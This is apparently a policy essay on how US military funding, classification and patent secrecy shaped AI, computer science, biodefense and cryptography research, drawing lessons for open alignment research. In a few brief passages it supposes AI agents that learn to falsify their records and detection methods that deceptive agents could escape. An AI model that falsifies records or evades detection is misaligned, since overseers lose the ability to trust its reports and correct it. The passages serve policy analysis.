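ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office turned AI from a handful of small projects into a discipline. It concentrated its money on MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford, and later added the Stanford Research Institute. J.C.R. Licklider, its first director, justified AI as a way to improve military command and control, but he defined it broadly enough to include language, vision, theorem proving and graphics. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and had few specific objectives. According to the National Research Council, researchers could regard their work in the first 10 to 15 years as essentially free of immediate applications. Allen Newell later recalled that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings."

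Most of this research was open, unlike military cryptography. Enrollment at the AI centers grew rapidly, and their graduates started research at other universities and took AI methods into companies. McCarthy's programming language LISP, which he began before ARPA's program, needed automatic memory management. Later languages unrelated to AI, such as Java, drew on the work done to provide it.

Broad grants to a few centers gave researchers freedom, but they also let a small number of officials and laboratory heads decide who got it. If the leading laboratories neglected a promising approach, its supporters had few other places to apply.

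### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to bar the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function." He wanted to weaken the military's hold on science. According to The Point, his amendment pushed military research strongly toward applications but did not shrink it. Some generals welcomed the restriction, because studies in the 1960s had found that their research budgets produced disappointingly little they could use. Congress replaced some of the lost support for basic research by giving more money to civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation.

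For AI researchers, the main change after the Mansfield Amendment was that ARPA officials wanted interim reports and tangible results. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. The amendment was not the only reason for the closer scrutiny. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for Congress and the Pentagon to question. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of AI for the British government, and an American panel raised some of the same doubts. ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision. Because all these pressures pushed in the same direction, nobody can isolate the amendment's effect.

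The agency's speech program is an example of the new style. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand continuous speech. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came close to the original targets and may have exceeded them, but the agency had not settled in advance how to test it. Some managers considered the program a failure, and the agency canceled the planned second phase. But most of the work's value emerged after the agency judged it at five years. Carnegie Mellon students had developed a statistical approach that borrowed from outside mainstream AI, and James and Janet Baker later founded a company based on it, Dragon Systems. In 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

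### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years. It wanted faster computers and more capable AI, more graduate students in both fields, and a quicker transfer of university research to the defense industry. To interest the armed services, DARPA organized the work around three applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

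The table combines the National Research Council's figures for basic and applied AI research. Strategic Computing counts as applied research.

| Federal funding for AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Pentagon | 32.1 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| Basic, other agencies | 12.0 | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| Applied, Pentagon | 56.5 | 159.5 | 178.0 |
| Applied, other agencies | 5.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
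| Total | 105.6 | 252.0 | 274.0 |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 32% | 31% |

Funding for basic AI research almost doubled in four years, but its share of the total fell, so the field became more applied even though fundamental work had more money than ever. More than half of the growth in basic research funding came from outside the Pentagon, whose own basic funding fell between 1987 and 1988. If the civilian agencies had been cutting their budgets, as the White House proposes for 2027, funding for basic research would have grown much less.

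The program also attracted private investment, much of which did poorly. Investors backed companies that sold expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and companies that sold expensive computers designed to run LISP. Ordinary workstations soon became good enough to replace these computers, and the LISP machine industry collapsed. A small change in knowledge or practice could make many expert systems useless. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the large military projects, and DARPA shifted its interest from AI to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

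Speech recognition did better. After the earlier argument about testing, DARPA and its researchers agreed on test methods in advance and held annual evaluations on common tasks. University and company teams from several countries took part, and each could see which techniques worked and adopt them. Products improved quickly, although critics thought the shared tests discouraged unusual approaches. Alignment researchers could use similar tests, and military buyers might pay for them.

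### Why the terms of the money mattered

ARPA's early grants let researchers change direction when they found something unexpected, and also paid for students who later took the ideas elsewhere. Strategic Computing funded students and universities too, but its large projects committed contractors to delivering working systems by set dates before anyone knew whether the underlying methods were good enough. When a method failed, the contractor had a reason to patch the demonstration rather than study the failure. Defense companies also had less reason than universities to tell competitors what had gone wrong.

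The same difference could matter for the supply-office agent that learns to falsify its records. A company with a three-year contract to make the agent reliable might add a check for each kind of false entry testers found, while a researcher with a broad grant could spend those years studying why such agents learn to deceive and publish the findings.

The contrast between the two periods is only suggestive, because the field had changed along with the contracts. Researchers in the 1960s were working in a new field, where early successes come more easily. By the 1980s they were trying to make immature methods work in aircraft and vehicles, and broad grants might have produced disappointing results too. Neither period had another American AI program of similar size, without military goals, to serve as a comparison.

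The military's place in the market has changed even more. According to The Point, private companies funded 33% of American research and development in 1960 and 71% in 2019, while the federal share fell to 21%. In 1965 an AI researcher who disliked ARPA's terms had few other places to find a large computer. Now a frontier lab can offer more compute than most government programs, so the Pentagon has less power to steer AI as a whole. It could still steer a specialty with few other funders, where a modest defense program might matter as much as ARPA did to AI in the 1960s.

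## Biodefense and DARPA computing after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government changed its funding of two established fields. In microbiology, it added a large amount of money for research on possible biological weapons. In computer science, DARPA kept its spending roughly level but gave much less of it to universities. Year-by-year figures exist for both changes, and scientists and officials argued publicly about what they meant.

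### The biodefense boom

US spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005, according to Ari Schuler, an analyst at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity. Research was only part of this spending. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), increased its biodefense budget from $42 million to $1.66 billion over the same years.

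In March 2005 *Science* published Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, a protest to the director of NIH signed by 758 microbiologists. All of them had received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology or helped to review them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They therefore knew the system well but also had an interest in how NIH spent its money. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who organized the letter, had searched NIH's records for grants awarded before and after the change in policy.

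| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bioweapons agents, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% |

Model microbes are well-understood organisms, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli*, that biologists study to learn how bacteria work in general. If the three categories do not overlap, the number of grants outside biodefense fell by a third even though the total rose by 8%.

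The signatories called this "a misdirection of NIH priorities." Six of them worked at the University of California, San Francisco, which reported their complaint that a handful of bioweapons agents were drawing money away from problems such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia (UCSF, 2005). Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 NIH staff scientists soon joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

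### The reply from NIH

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, quickly called the figures misleading, as Miller reported in *Scientists*. Two weeks after the letter appeared, NIAID published a detailed answer with figures for its whole budget, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The 2005 grant numbers in the table are NIAID's estimates.

| NIAID research | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |
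|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense budget ($ million) | 42 | 1,162 | 1,658 |
| Other budget ($ million) | 1,999 | 2,445 | 2,646 |
| Biodefense project grants | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| Other project grants | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

NIAID's total budget doubled, and its budget for everything except biodefense grew by 32%, about as fast as the rest of NIH. NIAID also argued that biodefense had taken no money from general microbiology, because the biodefense money had never been available for other research. The administration had decided to spend it on countermeasures against bioterrorism, and would have given it to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security if not to NIH.

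The number of other grants did fall by 6% after 2003. NIAID blamed inflation, which raised the cost of each grant as the institute's budget leveled off. Fang and Casadevall (2009), in *NIH Peer Review Reform*, described the same shortage of money across NIH, which had recruited more scientists and made more commitments while its budget was growing than it could later support. That shortage would have hurt microbiologists even without a biodefense program.

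NIAID objected to Ebright's count on three grounds. His second period was eight months shorter than the first. He had searched the text of grant abstracts, which also picked up grants that mentioned plague but did not study the microbe that causes it. For basic bacterial research, he had counted only grants reviewed by four NIH panels, although 21 panels handled such work for NIAID in 2000 and 30 did in 2004.

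The first objection explains only part of the decline. If NIH awarded grants at an even pace, scaling the second period up to five years still leaves a fall of 32% for model microbes and 16% for other disease-causing microbes. The third objection is more serious, because the count for four panels would drop if biologists started sending their applications to other panels. NIAID counted grants from all the panels and found that the number for bacterial physiology rose sharply after the biodefense money arrived. But this count includes grants paid for with that money, so it can't show whether other bacterial research shrank.

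The categories were also open to dispute. NIAID's biodefense list covered more than 50 organisms, including salmonella, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which also cause many natural infections. Between 2000 and 2004, the institute's funding for outside research rose by 105% for tuberculosis and 270% for salmonella, partly with biodefense money. The biodefense budget also took over studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had supported, freeing those funds for other grants.

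NIAID's category of "other" research, by contrast, was too broad. It included HIV, immunology and much else, so a large fall in grants for model microbes might not show in its total. The evidence therefore rules out a general collapse of infectious disease research outside biodefense, at least up to 2003, but not a decline in the basic bacterial research that the signatories did.

Neither side measured how many scientists changed subjects. When asked whether researchers were leaving other work for biodefense, NIAID did not deny it, but answered that these researchers were still adding to general knowledge of infectious disease, and that experienced influenza researchers had moved quickly to study SARS when it appeared. This argument is good where the methods and results are shared, but weaker if a scientist leaves a question that nobody else is studying.

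### The cost of the security rules

In the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, Congress also tightened control over "select agents," the listed microbes and toxins that could be used as weapons. Laboratories had to screen their staff, guard their samples and document every transfer. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government expected the rules to cost more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 each in the following year.

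In a 2010 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for the laws' effects by comparing published research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. A change that appeared in research on all three organisms was probably not due to the laws.

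After 2002, both regulated fields published more papers and attracted more new authors, although many people had expected the rules to drive scientists away. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that other feared harms did not appear either, including a mass exodus of American scientists and control of the work by a small group of institutions. The US Army collaborated more than before. However, authors entered and left the regulated fields faster than in the control field, and American anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreigners in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

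The largest effect was on the cost per paper. *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 review, reports Dias and colleagues' figures for papers per million dollars of US funding. The number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, raising the average cost of a paper from about $59,000 to $333,000. It fell from 14 to 6 for Ebola and from 26 to 17 in the control field. Relative to the control, the cost of a paper rose almost fourfold for anthrax and by about half for Ebola.

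Regulation alone does not explain even these smaller increases. Biodefense funding rose suddenly, unlike funding in the control field, and a new laboratory spends on staff and equipment for years before it publishes much. NIAID also wanted vaccines and drugs from its biodefense program, and a successful vaccine project may produce few papers.

The rules probably caused part of the increase, judging by interviews with researchers. According to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that they were paying for guards, cameras and walls out of research money. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said that she got access to its most secure rooms in about a month in 1998, while newcomers now waited six to nine months just to start training in a less restricted room.

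The rules also affected people outside biodefense. John Galgiani of the University of Arizona studied valley fever, a lung disease that was spreading in southern Arizona. He depended on patient samples, but the laboratories that used to supply them found the new transport rules so burdensome that they destroyed the samples instead, according to The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research*.

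### DARPA's computing money leaves the universities

Academic computer scientists had relied on DARPA since the early 1960s. By 2005 many believed it was abandoning long-term research, but they had only anecdotes as evidence. DARPA organizes its budget by military goal, so no budget line shows what it spends on computer science. In March 2005, staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the figures, and DARPA went through more than 400 projects to find them. Its answer appears in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing that May.

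DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% of the total to 21%. The agency explained the decline program by program.

| Program | To universities, 2001 ($ million) | To universities, 2004 ($ million) | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 67 | 14 | Research gave way to building supercomputers |
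| Intelligent software | 28 | 8 | The methods went into military applications |
| Computer security | 20 | 4 | DARPA classified more of the program |
| Asymmetric threats | 11–12 | 0 | Congress canceled the program |
| All computer science | 214 | 123 | |

University funding fell slightly more in the four programs combined than it did overall, so universities must have gained a little elsewhere. More than half of the overall decline came from supercomputing, where companies such as IBM and Cray took over as the work moved from design to construction. Another eighth came from an antiterrorism program that Congress ended over privacy concerns. Classification directly explains only the loss in computer security, about a sixth of the decline. But DARPA also said that classified funding for computing had "increased markedly" and that universities received none of it. Without a figure for that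 increase, outsiders can't tell how much open research that money might have supported.

IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* points out that the university figures leave out money that arrived through subcontracts. DARPA found $75 million in such subcontracts for 2003, across all fields. If the agency had replaced some direct grants with contracts to companies that then hired universities, part of the decline would be a change in bookkeeping. However, the loss appears to have been real. According to data from the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments, DARPA's share of research funding at leading departments fell by about half between 1999 and 2004.

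### Milestones, citizenship and secrecy

DARPA had also changed the terms of its remaining university funding. It reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months and could cancel them at each review. A professor whose idea needed five years of work therefore had a reason to propose a project that would show results within a year.

Many grants excluded graduate students who were not American citizens. Leonard Kleinrock of UCLA, who helped develop the internet's predecessor, turned down DARPA money when he learned of this condition, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the House Committee on Science. Such a rule restricts computer science departments more than most because many of their students are foreign.

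Officials could also seek secrecy after research had begun. A DARPA program on networks of small sensors had paid universities to write software for public release. When the military wanted to use the technology, officials asked researchers at UCLA to remove public links to it. Edward Lee of Berkeley agreed not to publish a final report, although he had told the agency that the data were already widely available. DARPA replied that the university research remained unclassified and that the agency meant to protect only the source code and the military applications. It had also increased the program's university funding from a planned $18.8 million to $26.1 million.

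Computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson argued in a Science editorial that these policies discouraged universities from taking part. They pointed out that DARPA had funded long-term, unclassified computing research through several earlier wars. They also thought the agency had moved from advancing the field to turning existing knowledge into equipment, and had left the NSF to support the rest. Lazowska told the Times that the government was "killing the goose that laid the golden egg." Robert Kahn, a former DARPA official and a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocol, disagreed, saying people wanted the agency to stay the same but times had changed.

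### DARPA's defense

Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, denied that he had turned against universities or basic research. The agency's budget for basic research (6.1) had grown from $55 million in 1999 to $170 million in 2005, and universities received about $450 million a year directly from DARPA across all fields. He argued that DARPA pays for solutions to military problems and has never owed any discipline a fixed share. Its projects now combined computing with biology, materials and electronics, so computer scientists had a smaller part in them. He also said DARPA still supported ambitious work, such as computers that learn from their users and artificial arms controlled by thought.

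Tether's figures are compatible with his critics' complaint, because funding for basic research can triple and total university funding can hold steady while open computer science loses nearly half its money. Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, noted that Tether's emphasis on multidisciplinary work differed from the explanation DARPA had given the Senate two months earlier, which cited classification and the move from research to construction.

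Tether's other main argument was that the critics never identified a specific problem that was going unsolved. It was fair to ask for one, and the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, asked two of the witnesses to respond in writing. But a full answer is hard to give, because nobody can list the discoveries that canceled or unwritten proposals would have led to. Two years earlier, Tether had said that DARPA was short of ideas rather than money, which surprised computer scientists who could not get funding for their ideas.

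### What the National Science Foundation could replace

The NSF made up for part of the loss. Its budget in the government's main program for open computing research rose from $643 million in 2002 to $803 million in the 2006 request, while DARPA's fell from $263 million to $176 million. The NSF's increase was larger than DARPA's cut, so open computing research as a whole did not necessarily shrink. The field mostly lost DARPA's kind of support, in which a program manager could back an unusual idea quickly and on a large scale.

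Individual researchers still found money much harder to get. The share of computing proposals that the NSF accepted fell from 31% in 1999 to 16% in 2004, and the share for computer security was 8%. The House committee's staff could not determine how much of the decline DARPA had caused. The 24 leading departments had also hired nearly 300 additional professors, scientists from other fields had begun to apply, and the NSF had chosen to make its grants larger. Patterson turned to companies to pay for his next project.

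Congress started to push back within months. Harsha reported that in July 2005 senators proposed two amendments to the annual defense authorization bill. One would have raised authorized funding for fundamental computer science at DARPA, and the other would have ordered a study of how the agency could attract the best university researchers. The proposals were signs of political support for a reversal, which had not yet happened.

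### How far the cases apply to alignment research

Computer security in 2005 is probably the closest match to alignment research now. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, which Lazowska co-chaired, estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 active specialists in the subject. In that small field, decisions about one DARPA program cut universities' funding from it by four fifths. The committee also found that military and intelligence agencies often classified their results, so nobody could use them to protect civilian software. Open alignment research is also a small field, and officials could have a similar reason to keep a method for catching deceptive AI agents secret, since it could help an adversary build one that escapes detection.

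The dispute over biodefense grants shows how counting grants by title can mislead. Suppose a researcher studies why AI agents falsify records and describes the project as "trustworthy autonomy" to suit a military funder. A search of grant titles would show less alignment research and more military research, even though she was doing the same work under the same publication rules. A search could also overcount alignment research if contractors began to call ordinary acceptance tests "alignment."

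The biodefense case is more favorable than the current AI budgets in one respect, because the money went to a civilian health agency that funded a good deal of general biology and whose panels reviewed biodefense applications alongside others. NIAID argued that a different agency might not have included academic microbiologists. Most of the new AI money in the 2027 request would go to Pentagon offices that buy drones and data centers, so alignment researchers have less reason to expect similar benefits. The NSF, which grew while DARPA withdrew, may also shrink now.

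Alignment research is less exposed than computer science was to a sudden loss of military grants, because it never depended on the Pentagon for most of its money. Rearmament could still reduce it in other ways, such as by leading defense employers to hire its researchers or by raising the price of computing. Security rules like those for anthrax would affect some alignment research more than the rest. Much of the work uses models that anyone can download, and requirements for a few laboratories would not make those experiments more expensive. But a government could restrict access to the most capable models to people with security clearances, which would limit who could study them.

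## Secrecy orders, classification and scientific publication

US law gives the government several ways to keep research from being published. Some apply only to work the government pays for, so they affect more researchers when the defense budget grows. Others apply to anyone, including a company that has never taken public money.

### Rules that come with government money

Classification is the strictest rule tied to government money. Under a 2009 executive order by President Obama, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They must not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. The government therefore generally cannot classify a professor's research on AI agents if a private grant funds it, but it can if she does the same work under a classified contract.

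Officials often classify more than they need to. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a notice in which the Air Force blamed outdated tools for frequent over-classification and reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI software to help with classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought the software could reduce over-classification but might also make mistakes faster.

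Unclassified work can be restricted too. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts requires the contractor to get written approval before releasing unclassified information about the project. The clause makes an exception for fundamental research, but only if the contracting officer has agreed in writing that the project qualifies. If a university doesn't negotiate that agreement, a doctoral student could need the Pentagon's permission to publish her thesis.

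The exception goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel found in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it came from open scientific communication. Spying, legal purchases and illegal exports mattered much more. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the small part that needed protection.

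The Corson panel also described a gray area where limited restrictions might make sense. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application, and have direct military uses or involve production techniques. It also had to offer the Soviet Union a large near-term military benefit, and its only sources had to be the United States and equally careful allies. Much of today's AI research is moving quickly and has military uses, but it fits the last condition badly because China has strong AI laboratories of its own.

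President Reagan adopted the panel's main idea in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the government must classify fundamental research (work that scientists ordinarily publish) at a university if national security requires controlling it. The government may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it to. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

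A 2010 Pentagon memorandum connected this policy to the stages of the research budget. It treats basic research (6.1) as fundamental wherever it takes place, and applied research (6.2) as fundamental when a university does it on campus, with rare exceptions. The 2027 request would cut funding for both stages and increase it for prototypes and upgrades, which the memorandum does not protect. A larger defense budget could therefore reduce funding for open research even if secrecy rules stayed the same.

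### Rules that reach private research

The Atomic Energy Act has the widest reach of any American secrecy law. Since 1946 it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The law makes no exception for private work.

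The US Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of information about nuclear weapons design, and no comparable law covers AI. The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

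Patent secrecy orders can apply to anyone who seeks an American patent. If a government agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, it can have the patent office withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. An inventor who violates the order can face two years in prison. These orders are rare in peacetime. The patent office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

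Export controls cover technical data as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in California can count as an export to the student's home country. The rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research, which protects most university work. They may still apply to unpublished details, such as the design of a controlled device that a company lent to a laboratory.

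In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published, and it left researchers free to publish papers about the models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Inventions held secret in the Second World War

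The harm from secrecy is hard to measure because officials choose to hide inventions they think are important. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, partly gets around this problem by studying the patent secrecy program of the Second World War. From July 1940 the patent office sent sensitive applications to reviewers from the military and other agencies, who considered whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could help the enemy. The program produced about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third at the height of the war.

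The government lifted almost all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from the summer of 1940 could have been secret for five years, and a similar one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. His second comparison group was about 13,000 patents that the reviewers had considered but left public.

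The comparison relies on later patents that cite the earlier ones. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that the two inventions were closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the normal difference between the two years. Patents that reviewers left public showed no such pattern. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on work, since the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

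He found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers and had a customer for the results. The difference matters for open alignment research because most people who do it would be outside any secret military program.

Companies also changed what they worked on. Those with a high share of secret patents in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some may have continued the research and kept it as a trade secret, but Gross doubts that this explains the result, since large companies would find it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet they reacted less.

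Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

The program kept information out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped in both patents and books. This is good evidence that inventors obeyed the orders. But it doesn't measure how much Germany or Japan would have gained from reading the patents, and the program's drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefit of denying them that gain.

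### Secrecy orders after 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime system permanent, with some protection for inventors. Each order now lasts one year unless an agency renews it, and the inventor can appeal.

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such orders. They wanted to know how much follow-on work disappeared while an invention was secret, which Gross could not observe because American patents did not list citations until 1947. But nobody can cite an invention that nobody can see, so they looked one step further back.

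Suppose a 1985 patent describes a new antenna. In 1990 another engineer improves it, and the government makes the improvement secret. The researchers would count how many later patents cited the 1985 patent, then compare that count with the counts for similar 1985 antenna patents that had been cited equally often by 1990 but whose 1990 improvements were public. If secrecy does no harm, both groups should lead to the same number of later inventions.

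The main comparison covers 505 patents with a secret improvement and 1,244 with only public ones. It includes only secrecy orders that lasted more than three years, to make sure that secrecy had caused a real delay. The patents with a secret improvement received 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy period. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a fall of 41%, based on the average of 3.31 for both groups together. The fall is about 36% when measured against the average for patents with only public improvements.

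The table gives each reduction as a share of the average for both groups together.

| What the researchers counted | During secrecy | Up to five years after publication |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | −41% | −45% |
| Citations from Pentagon research contractors | −27% | −34% |
| Citations from everyone else | −72% | −65% |
| Later patents with similar text | −24% | −28% |

The loss was larger outside the defense industry, as in the wartime study, which makes it less likely that follow-on work continued in secret at defense companies. The fall in patents with similar text suggests the result does not depend only on how people cite. A different statistical method gave smaller reductions in citations, of 29% and 33%.

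As a check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues repeated the analysis for secrecy orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. This supports their method, because these orders caused little or no extra delay. The patent office typically took nearly two years to grant an ordinary patent and published nothing before then. A year of secrecy could still do harm in a field where researchers normally publish within weeks.

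The method can't fully rule out that officials imposed long secrecy orders in specialties that were about to slow down anyway. Still, both studies find that secrecy reduced later inventions, even though they cover different periods and use different comparisons. Neither percentage applies directly to alignment research, which appears mostly in papers and rarely in patents. A secrecy order would not affect a paper unless its authors had also applied for a patent.

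### Cryptography from 1977 to 2000

Cryptography, the study of codes that keep information private, is the closest historical case to AI. Governments did almost all the research until the 1970s, when university researchers began to make major discoveries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reason to worry that published research would make both tasks harder.

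In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers before a conference at Cornell, warning that speakers who discussed cryptography might violate arms export laws. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen, and nobody was prosecuted. Stanford advised Martin Hellman, a cryptographer there, that students would be more vulnerable than a professor in a court case, so he presented his students' papers while they stood beside him.

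The following year the government imposed patent secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and other inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement with the researchers. A study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA seldom objected to what they sent.

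Voluntary review worked only as long as everyone with a copy cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. Xerox agreed, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

The courts became involved after Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is a form of speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Before it could, the government relaxed most of the rules. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on how far the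 government can restrict the publication of code.

### "Sensitive" research after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies used labels such as "sensitive but unclassified" more often. The labels had no common definition, and a university could accept a grant without knowing what it would be allowed to publish. In 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to replace these labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information. The new system has clearer categories, but it still allows the government to restrict contract work without classifying it.

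In 2011 two teams found genetic changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health funded both. In December a US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It was the board's first recommendation of this kind.

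The plan was to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, for example to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. But nobody had a workable system for deciding who those scientists were. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within a few months. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his paper to an American journal.

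American policy has since focused more on which experiments to fund. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous until they had written new rules. A funding decision can prevent a dangerous result, whereas a journal editor sees the paper only after several people know how to do the experiment.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

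In 2026 AI companies were in much the same position as the university cryptographers of the 1970s. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work. One of its fears was that China could steal the results.

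VandeHei called it unclear whether all the companies had complied by pausing, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that all three had. It said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half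 of 2027.

The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Geo News. AI company employees might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the agency might see any significant finding first, and companies might have to limit what their customers can do with AI in cryptography. Reuters could not determine whether these measures would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

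The older legal tools fit this case poorly. The companies paid for the research themselves, so the government would struggle to classify it without their agreement. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and the export rules generally exempt published work. This may be why the NSA began with a request, but a company that also needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

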